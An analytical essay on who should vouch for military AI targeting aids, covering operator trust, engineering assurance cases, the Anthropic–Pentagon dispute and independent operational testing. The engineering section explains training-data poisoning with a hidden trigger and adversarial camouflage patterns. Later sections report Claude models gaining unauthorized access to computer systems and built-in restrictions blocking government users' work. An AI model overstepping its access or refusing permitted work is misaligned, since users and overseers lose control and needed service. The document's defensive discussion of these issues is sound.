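|---|---|---|
| The unit keeps the aid: chance that it is the good version | 73% | 53% |
| The unit drops the aid: chance that it is the bad version | 78% | 75% |

When commanders press units to adopt a system, adoption is little better evidence of its quality than a coin toss. Refusal remains nearly as informative as it would be without the pressure, because a unit that defies its commanders usually has a reason. On these numbers, the Pentagon would learn more from the units that stopped using Maven than from the growth in Maven's user count to more than 100,000.

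Convenience can have the same effect without any orders. A program that summarizes the night's reports may save a staff officer two hours, which the officer will welcome just as much when the summary is incomplete.

*Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, argues that the real test of innovation is integration. A brilliant tool that nobody uses fails that test, and adoption figures can expose the failure.

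### Errors that operators do not see

Even an operator who is free to choose sees only some of a system's errors. A gunner who looks again can catch the mistake when the aid calls a truck a tank, but when the aid misses a tank, no label appears for the gunner to check. A crew that examines only the vehicles the aid flags will judge it entirely by its false alarms until a missed tank opens fire, and in smoke the aid misses four tanks in ten.

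In *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), an article for Radio Svoboda, Martyshchenko quotes a speaker who calls AI targeting "super" because it can spot a target a kilometer away that "you may not even see." This helps operators find targets, but an operator who can't see the object can't tell at that moment whether the software has identified it correctly.

Commanders' praise is similarly incomplete evidence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Conley can count the aircraft that came home, but he can only estimate how many would have come home without the tool. The experience of one user, or one command, is also a small sample. Such testimony is a good reason to test the tool quickly and use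 it more widely if it passes.

One remedy is to give AI jobs whose results people can check. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that in narrow uses operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. Operators can then second-guess the machine. This doesn't work for tasks too large or too fast for anyone to have that intuition, which are the tasks where AI is most promising.

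The sharpest challenge to Plummer comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group where he was a senior policy director when he wrote his article. In an April 2026 paper, the group argues that nobody can rely on operators to spot AI failures consistently in real time, because a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. It calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy tampering "upstream design problems, not operator problems."

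Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a harsher account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns than Razin and Alexander, who hold that the operators had time to halt both engagements. It puts the interval between detection and impact in the first shootdown at under ten seconds. In the second, a tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status to prepare them, and the order automatically started an engagement. The director either did not know that it would or forgot under pressure. Operators could not have discovered that feature safely through combat experience, however much they had.

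The two positions are compatible if operators judge a system over weeks and nobody expects them to catch each error in seconds. Maven's history supports this division with two cases in which people noticed poor performance without having to recognize a particular false label while a missile was in the air. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that Maven's early training data came from Afghanistan, and that the system proved of little use when the military used it to track refugees in Ukraine. People noticed, and developers added satellite images of Ukraine. The soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed.

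Plummer's phrase "decisive standard" suggests that operator confidence is enough to approve a system. That would conflict with his colleagues' view, because he pictures the operator deciding "in the moment", which is when they say the operator's judgment is least dependable. His argument is stronger as a case for giving operators a veto. No system should be fielded if the people who must use it have tried it properly and don't want it, but their approval should not excuse it from any other test.

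Americans for Responsible Innovation and Plummer still disagree about timing. The group wants vendors to demonstrate robustness, explainability and several other qualities before they win a contract. It also wants them to supply a model card, a standard document listing gaps in the training data, known failures and uses to avoid. Plummer associates explainability with the lawyers' definition, and he wants looser contracts so that units can start experimenting early. If every change to Underdog had needed a new certificate before pilots could try it, the fifth version might not have reached them by the summer of 2025.

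Separating trials from combat use would ease the conflict. A unit could try an uncertified aid on a training range, against vehicles whose identity it already knew, and send its complaints directly to the vendor. Those trials would help fill in the model card, which the unit would need before it fired on anything the aid had labeled. In Ukraine the front line is often the only realistic test range, so pilots there would have to accept more of the risk themselves.

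## The case for engineers and developers

The case for engineers is that they can know some facts about how a system behaves before any soldier uses it. For example, the engineers who designed Patriot's launch sequence could have told its crews before 2003 that readying the launchers would also start an engagement.

### What engineers can find out

An engineer who trained the imaginary target-recognition aid can count how many of its training images show each condition. If only 2,000 of 100,000 show smoke, the engineer can expect the aid to have trouble with smoke, months before a gunner runs into the problem. The count may also expose gaps that a soldier would never think to look for. For example, if every picture of an enemy tank was taken in summer, the model may have partly learned to recognize green fields.

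Engineers can also estimate how the aid will perform outside its training data. For example, they can remove every image of snow, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the snow images. The drop in accuracy gives a rough idea of how the aid will perform in other conditions it wasn't trained on.

An enemy can plant weaknesses in a model by tampering with its training data. Suppose it slips in 200 images of tanks with an orange panel on the turret, each falsely labeled "truck." The model learns to associate the panel with trucks. Ordinary test images don't include the panel, so the aid still scores 90% in clear air, and gunners notice no problem until the enemy bolts orange panels to its tanks. A tester is unlikely to guess the trigger, but an engineer who knows where every image came from might trace the bad batch.

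An enemy can also attack the finished model. A classifier turns an image's pixels into a score for each label, such as "truck", and anyone with a copy of the classifier can calculate which small pixel changes would raise that score fastest. The enemy can then print a similar pattern on camouflage netting. Engineers can do the same calculation first, find out how small a change fools the classifier, and retrain it on the altered images.

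Updates can also introduce new errors, even when they raise overall accuracy. Suppose the old version labels 900 of 1,000 stored test images correctly and the new one 920. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and made 40 new ones, and all 40 could be on images of friendly ambulances. An engineer can discover this by running both versions on the same images, but a gunner who has spent months learning when to trust the old version gets no warning.

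### An assurance case for the aid

Engineers can assemble such facts into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The argument breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a skeptic can see which step to challenge.

The large claim about the aid might be that it labels at least 88% of vehicles correctly in clear air and shows no label in smoke. The argument is that this claim will hold if five smaller claims are true.

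| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The training images cover the vehicles and terrain the unit will meet | A count of images by vehicle type, season and distance |
| The aid is accurate on images it has not seen | 900 correct labels on 1,000 new images taken in clear air |
| It detects smoke and withholds its labels | Trials with smoke generators at several densities |
| Nobody has tampered with the data or the model | Records of each image's origin, and logs of who had access |
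| The unit has the version that the engineers tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files |

The fingerprints are close to conclusive, but the reasoning fails at the claim about accuracy on new images. A score of 900 out of 1,000 supports a true rate of roughly 88% to 92%, but only for images like those in the test.

An engineer checking a program that calculates where a shell will land can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and work out what the program will do with a range and wind speed that nobody has tried. A neural network that identifies tanks has no lines of code for "tank." Its behavior depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read from them how it will label an unfamiliar picture. Anyone who uses test results to predict how it will label new images is therefore assuming that the battlefield will resemble the test, and the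 enemy is trying to make the two differ.

Engineers can't fully prove that an AI system labels tanks correctly, because nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a tank. They can still prove mathematically that the surrounding software always hides the label when a smoke reading passes a limit, because that rule can be defined exactly.

Engineers can add safeguards that don't rely on a network recognizing its own limits. If a simple visibility sensor switches off a classifier's labels in smoke, the case for trusting the classifier no longer depends on the network detecting that it can't label objects reliably. This works for a classifier with a narrow job, but a general language model in charge of a weapon would need a far longer list of conditions and the correct choices for them. In 2026, one developer told the Pentagon that its models weren't ready to control weapons.

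### What Anthropic claimed

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

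Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the limits as engineering advice. In a January email to the Pentagon, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Amodei (2026) called frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He also allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

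Anthropic was making three kinds of claim at once, and engineers have special authority on only one of them.

| Kind of claim | What Anthropic held | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Today's models can't safely select and attack targets alone | Tests of a particular model in a particular weapon |
| Ethics | Mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal | Public debate and legislation |
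| Contract | Its contracts had never included the two uses, and it would not add them | Negotiation, or a different supplier |

If Claude never made a mistake, the reliability objection to autonomous weapons would disappear, but the ethical objection to surveillance would grow stronger, because flawless surveillance is more intrusive. Anthropic also had a reliability objection to surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

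Amodei's public statement gave no error rate. The restriction was also a flat ban, with no agreed test that a model could pass to lift it. An aircraft manufacturer that publishes a maximum safe speed can back it with flight data, and nobody treats that limit as interference in military command. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position with a limit backed by similar data. Still, the lack of a figure doesn't count in the weapon's favor. Directive 3000.09 requires officials to verify that an autonomous weapon works before they field it, and doesn't require the supplier to prove that it fails.

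The claim also has a shelf life. It described the models of February 2026, and their successors need fresh tests.

### The Pentagon's case

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but would not let any vendor hold a veto over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*. The Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes." On this account, the dispute was mainly about who decides, and the Pentagon has a strong case on that question.

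A private company that forbids something the law allows is making national policy without answering to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance, but neither can remove the head of the company. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. If each of the eight suppliers on the most classified networks added its own exceptions, a headquarters would need to know which model each tool runs on before using any of them in an emergency.

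The military may also have no time to consult a supplier. A defense official described a meeting at which the Pentagon's technology chief, Under Secretary Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let Claude be used for missile defense. Whichever account is right, people can disagree in good faith about where "autonomous" begins, and they can't settle that with a supplier while a missile is in the air.

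An officer relying on any AI model also needs to know what it will refuse, because to a gunner, an aid that declines to answer is no better than a broken one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov.

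According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned about "undisclosed guardrails" in Anthropic's products. As with the orange panel, ordinary testing could miss a refusal that only a rare request triggers. Developers' knowledge helps them find hidden behavior, but it would also help them conceal it.

None of this addresses the reliability claim. The Army can legally buy an aid that is right 60% of the time in smoke. A contract for "all lawful purposes" lets the Pentagon decide how to use the model, and also makes it responsible for finding out whether the model works. Officials who overrule a supplier's engineers on a technical point need their own test results. The joint research Anthropic offered might have produced some.

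### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it didn't, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

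After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told defense contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

Michael set out the technical case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors. The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

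Much of Michael's technical case failed in California. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate before anyone approves it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

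The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more receptive to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict." Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a department unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it.

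On September 25, a federal court voted 2–1 to uphold the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorized. Katsas also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI.

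The wording of the statutes helps explain the split. The statute in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary," while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person." An American supplier that openly sets limits on its product fits the second description more easily.

The two rulings are closer on the engineering than they look. As Lin found, a model already on a Pentagon network can't change while a soldier is using it, but the next model could arrive with new restrictions, as Katsas feared. Lin observed that the government never explained in the record why its own tests would miss them. Those tests would probably catch a broad refusal and might miss a rare one, whichever company made the model.

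On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Unless the court has acted since, as of December 2026 a court has struck down one designation and the other remains in force.

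The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Claude without waiting for the courts. It had moved 90% by September 10, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it planned to move the rest by October.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude could reliably run a weapon, and changing supplier doesn't settle the question, because Amodei's claim covered frontier systems in general, including those of rivals. *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to contracts for all lawful purposes by late February. But more than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter backing Anthropic. The letter supported Anthropic's position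 as a whole, so it can't show how many signatories doubted the models' reliability and how many objected on principle.

### What developers want and what they can't see

Developers are judging a product they hope to sell. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that contract records The Intercept sued to obtain reveal "an intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company hoping for a larger contract has a reason to test its system only in favorable conditions.

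A developer that calls its own product unready is more believable, because it may lose money by doing so. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million. But the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Amodei's position had also won support from employees and could help to recruit idealistic engineers as the company headed toward a stock market listing. Fear of legal liability can also make a developer cautious. A developer's warning still deserves more weight than its endorsement, but officials should ask for the test results behind both.

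Developers of large models also know less about their products than makers of small classifiers do. Nobody can read all the text used to train a language model, let alone trace each answer back to it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and it later said it was still analyzing them. The incidents support Amodei's doubts about reliability and are a reason not to assume that developers can predict what their models will do.

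Developers may not know the mission either. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude, so it doesn't know whether a given unit is summarizing weather reports or ranking targets. This ignorance contributed to its quarrel with the Pentagon. An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported it. Lin found nothing in the government's record showing whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the operation's legality or morality. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. If the executive had a technical concern, operators needed to hear it, but what reached the Pentagon's leaders sounded like a challenge to their authority.

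Finally, engineers can be satisfied with a system that fails its users. Suppose the aid switches itself off in smoke, as claimed in its assurance case, but requires a new password every ten minutes for security. If soldiers leave it in the truck as a result, every claim in the assurance case is still true, because none of them is about whether soldiers will use the aid.

### The firms in the middle

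An integrator, a firm that fits a model into a military system, often works between the developer and the operator. Most accounts of responsibility for military AI leave integrators out. Plummer's three groups don't include them, and the public argument in February was between the Pentagon and a developer. Yet the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and those partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. In 2024, Palantir, Maven's main developer, partnered with Anthropic and Amazon to offer Claude on systems that the military and spy agencies use.

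Integrators can change how well a model performs without changing the model. For example, they choose how confident the aid must be before it marks a vehicle as a tank. In the valley with 10 tanks among 100 vehicles, only half of the aid's "tank" labels were right. At a higher threshold, it might mark 7 tanks and only 2 other vehicles. Then 78% of the labels would be right, but the aid would miss three tanks instead of one.

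The lower threshold may suit a crew with time to check each label; otherwise the higher one may be better. The integrator, who chooses the threshold, is in the best position to know what the model can do and what the unit needs from it. The developer may never learn which threshold was chosen, and the gunner may not know that one exists. If the developer wrote the assurance case before the integrator chose the threshold, somebody has to test the aid again at that threshold and add the result to the case.

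## The case for independent testers

The integrator that raised the aid's threshold could test the new setting, but it would be grading its own work, and so would the developer. Congress saw the same problem in ordinary weapons, and in 1983 it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to have weapons judged by people who neither build nor buy them.

### What the office does by law

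Problems with several weapons led the Senate to approve the new office by 91 votes to 5. In a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* traces the office to the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. The Army did not fully work out how to test the Bradley until late in its development, and the vehicle then missed its requirements for weight, water crossing and the number of soldiers it could carry.

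The military services run most tests themselves. But a program under the office's oversight can't begin operational testing until the director approves the plan in writing, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. When a major program finishes testing, the director must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A weapon is *effective* if a unit can accomplish its mission with it, and *suitable* if the unit can keep it working safely with the training and support the unit will really have.

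The program can't enter full production until Congress has the director's report. *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, a CBS News report, calls this the office's "signoff," which is an overstatement because the Pentagon can still buy a weapon after the director reports that it failed.

Developmental testing comes first. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes it as comparing a system with its design requirements. Operational testing checks whether the system does what the military wanted it to do. The law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic conditions, of how well a weapon serves in combat when "typical military users" operate it.

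A developmental test of the imaginary aid might involve driving 500 vehicles past a camera on a mast and counting the correct labels. In an operational test, testers would give the aid to an ordinary platoon, tired and short of two trained gunners, and send the platoon against an opposing force that makes smoke and jams radios. They would count the enemy tanks the platoon stopped, the friendly trucks it fired on and the vehicles it lost. An aid that labels 450 of the 500 vehicles correctly could still fail the platoon if its display draws the gunner's eyes away from the sight at the wrong moment. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

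### Why independence matters

The program manager and the commander, like the vendor, gain when the aid does well in a test. The program manager stays on schedule. The commander who asked for the aid gets it and can tell headquarters that the unit is adopting AI.

People running a program can produce a misleading test without lying. They can hold it on a clear day, discard a bad trial as unrepresentative, or try again after a failure. A system with a 50% chance of passing each trial will pass at least one of four about 94% of the time, and it will look ready if they report only the pass.

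William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, defends the operational test office from a buyer's point of view. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a program's managers and builders may not tell you whether you tested it properly. The services have their own test centers, but LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's center has "the clout" to get a fault fixed. He said the operational test office does, because Congress and the press pay attention to its annual report.

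DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists four systems as effective, four as partly effective and three as ineffective, out of the 11 whose effectiveness the office could assess. The office judged only three of 13 systems suitable. Over the previous nine years, roughly half of the systems it assessed had passed on each measure. Common faults included immature software, poor network connections, designs that didn't suit their users, and inadequate training and manuals. A laboratory test without soldiers would miss many of these. The numbers are small and the year's reports include early assessments of systems still in development, so four in 11 isn't a pass rate for finished weapons, but someone had thought each of those systems ready for soldiers to try.

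The director is independent of the programs but not of the defense secretary, who sets the office's staffing and may badly want a program to succeed.

### How testers would evaluate the aid

The office's rules for AI, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), start with data. Developers train a model on one set of images, tune it on another, and share a third set with the testers so that both sides measure the model consistently. Testers also keep a fourth set that the developers never see. It shares no images with the other sets and includes scenes unlike those in the training data. Developers who have seen the test images can unintentionally build an aid that works well only on those images.

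Testers then evaluate the model inside the equipment that soldiers will use. Engineers may have to compress a model to fit a vehicle's small computer, for example, and the manual requires testers to consider whether the compression changes the model's behavior. Testers must also evaluate the consequences of the system's errors.

To choose test conditions, the office favors designed experiments, which vary several conditions in a planned pattern instead of one at a time. Suppose testers care about smoke, darkness, distance and whether the vehicle is moving. With two settings for each, there are 16 combinations. If testers run each combination once, eight trials have smoke and eight don't. The same 16 trials also split evenly on darkness, distance and movement, so testers don't need a separate experiment for each condition.

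The pattern also reveals conditions that reduce accuracy more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose smoke alone cuts the aid's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and darkness alone cuts it to 85%. A team that tested them separately might expect about 55% in smoke at night. The true figure could be 35%, which the team would learn only by running trials in those conditions.

Live trials can't cover every kind of battle, so testers also use simulations. The office insists that they validate the simulations, partly by comparing predictions with the results of physical tests. If the aid scores 60% in real smoke and 80% in simulated smoke, the simulated smoke is probably too thin or too even, and the simulation is a poor guide to battles that can't be staged. In fiscal 2025 the office rejected one test plan and one master plan, both because the programs lacked the resources to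 validate their simulations. The AI manual also calls for tests that combine live and simulated elements, partly so that testers can repeat a particular scenario.

Testers also measure the crew. The manual calls for data on accuracy, unintended actions, response time and usability, and for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. The office also surveys operators about workload, fatigue and frustration, because there is often no other way to learn about them, and it stresses scientific survey design. Asking crews with and without the aid how hard each engagement was can show whether it reduces their workload, whereas asking gunners whether they like it mostly measures enthusiasm. This gives operators much of the hearing that Plummer wants. But the testers also know what every vehicle was, so they can identify a crew that was comfortable with the aid but wrong about a vehicle.

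An update can make all these results obsolete. The manual therefore requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and to continue after fielding. The services must also retest any upgrade that materially changes a system's performance, according to DAU. For a system on a 90-day cycle like Maven's, that could mean four rounds of retesting a year.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the aid did. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which includes the language models that the Pentagon now wants to deploy within 30 days of release. The office planned to add both once the test procedures matured.

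### Maven and the oversight list

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists both computer vision and generative AI among Maven's basic capabilities. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to produce and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. The manual would cover the software that finds a vehicle in an image, but not the language model that helps decide which vehicle to strike first.

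Maven isn't on the office's oversight list of September 30, 2025, which has 173 entries. A program can qualify if it is expensive, draws strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical warfighting capability. Maven seems to meet at least two of these criteria. The list includes the Air Force's payroll software and TITAN, an Army targeting station that Palantir builds.

Maven's unusual history may explain its absence from the list. Responsibility for it has moved several times within the Pentagon, according to CSIS, and for years it was not a program of record, a formal acquisition program with stable funding. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department in March to make it one by the end of the fiscal year. In his memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation," but that alone doesn't put Maven under the operational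 test office. The office may have added Maven to the list after September 2025, and it may have had some oversight of the program in earlier years.

Military units have run their own trials. Smith (2025) reported in *Air Force Tests Combat Use of Palantir’s Maven AI System* that an Air Force squadron at Nellis tested whether combining Maven with another AI tool, Maverick, could improve targeting. Such a trial can show whether the software saves time, but it isn't independent testing, because the squadron belongs to a service that wants to use it.

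### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and end all contractor support. The order reduced the office's civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant, nonessential or not statutorily required work that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its intended role as an oversight body and show more trust in the services and combatant commands.

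This argument has some merit, since the services have their own testers and the office's duties had grown well beyond the original law. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall called the office an "honest broker" in the eyes of Congress, but also called it burdensome and said that scaling it back "might make some sense." However, Warren and Norcross wrote that a year later the Pentagon had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

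Critics suspected another motive. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited sources who said the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a missile defense program, had partly triggered the order. "No testers, no failures," said Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office. But Golden Dome was still on the oversight list that September.

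Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the effects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) draws on interviews with the office's action officers, who each assess particular weapons. The officers said they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and thought this raised the risk that troops would get weapons with undocumented faults. The end of the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, for which Tate wrote, also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office has since regained some staff, and GAO counted 45 authorized civilian positions in January 2026.

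The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173, according to GAO's yearly figures. Breaking Defense reported that 90 programs came off after the order, but it gave 173 as the total in May 2025, before the removals. The drop overstates the loss of scrutiny, because the Pentagon had canceled or merged some of the programs and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, counts 99 removals. They include operational testing of the Army's new rifle, even though the office was created partly because of an earlier rifle, the M16.

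How the Pentagon buys an AI system may matter more than how many programs are on the oversight list. "Middle tier" programs use a streamlined route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, and action officers told GAO that the services might choose it to avoid operational testing. Only 15 of about 110 such programs were on the oversight list in February 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

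The office has also become less visible. On July 30, 2026, it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although POGO found that the files were still on the site in mid-August. If LaPlante is right that the office's influence comes from people reading its reports, removing the links weakens the office even where its testing is as good as before. Congress has at least pushed back on funding. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties.

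### Realism and delay

Even a fully staffed test office can't reproduce wartime conditions. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E says that modern American and foreign weapons need more airspace than its ranges have. It wants more and better equipment to imitate enemy jamming. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two validated threat models available for their operational tests, and rival powers are developing weapons faster than testers can build accurate models of them. The Ukrainian pilots who reported on Russian jamming to drone makers such as NORDA didn't need to simulate it, because they encountered it in flight.

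In fiscal 2025 the office judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Causes of the shortfalls included range limits and programs' own choices, such as fielding a system before its operational test or testing a different version from the one troops received.

Range tests imitate war imperfectly, so they are better at exposing bad systems than at confirming good ones. If the aid fails behind a smoke generator on a range, it is unlikely to do well beside a burning oil tank, but it could pass the range test and still fail there.

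Distance from the developers also limits which methods testers can use. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that many new methods for testing AI don't suit Pentagon programs, because one organization builds the system and another tests it. For example, a method that relies on the training data is of little use to testers who can't get that data.

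The remaining objection is that testers don't suffer the consequences of delay. How much this matters depends on how long the test takes and how soon users would discover a bad system without it. Suppose a unit has 1,000 smoky sightings a month and its current aid makes 400 errors. A new version will make 200 errors a month if it is good and 600 if the update went wrong, and a test can show which. Each month spent testing a good version results in 200 avoidable errors, while skipping the test of a bad one adds 200 errors a month until somebody notices.

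| Length of the test | Time for users to notice a bad version | The test prevents more errors than it causes if the chance of a bad version is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 months | 8% |
| 3 months | 12 months | 20% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 50% |

On these numbers, a one-month test is worth running on most updates whose errors are hard to see. If users would catch the errors as quickly as a three-month test would, the test is worthwhile only if the update is more likely than not to be bad. A drone pilot sees many misses immediately, but a gunner may never learn that the aid failed to mark a tank. The case for testers is therefore stronger for the aid than for the drone, and shorter tests would strengthen it for both.

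The Defense Science Board's 2024 review proposed shortening them by testing continuously from early development into training and operations, because the military learns a great deal about a system after its formal tests end. The office's manual has since extended AI testing into operations, and its fiscal 2025 report proposes to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The rest of the Pentagon has been slower. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early, and Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the department had not acted on any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

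Continuous testing would also make independence harder to keep. A tester who has spent a year helping a program fix its early versions has some stake in the final one. Hidden test images offer some protection, and the office could give the final evaluation to someone who had not worked with the program. That would take more people, and in January the office had about one civilian position for every four systems on its list.

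## The case for commanders, lawyers and elected officials

A fully staffed test office could measure the aid's errors at every threshold an integrator might choose, but the results wouldn't show which threshold the Army ought to use. The case for commanders, lawyers and elected officials is that deciding how much error to accept is a choice of values, and so belongs to people with legal and political authority.

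### Two settings and a missing weight

Suppose the aid scans 1,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile and 900 are civilian. Engineers offer two settings, and testers measure both perfectly.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Hostile objects missed | 5 | 20 |
| Civilian objects wrongly flagged | 45 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 90% |

Setting A finds 15 more hostile objects than setting B but wrongly flags 36 more civilian ones. A is therefore preferable only if missing a hostile object is more than 2.4 times (36/15) as bad as wrongly flagging a civilian one. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still have reason to choose differently. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should choose B, and someone who would accept five wrong flags to avoid one miss should choose A.

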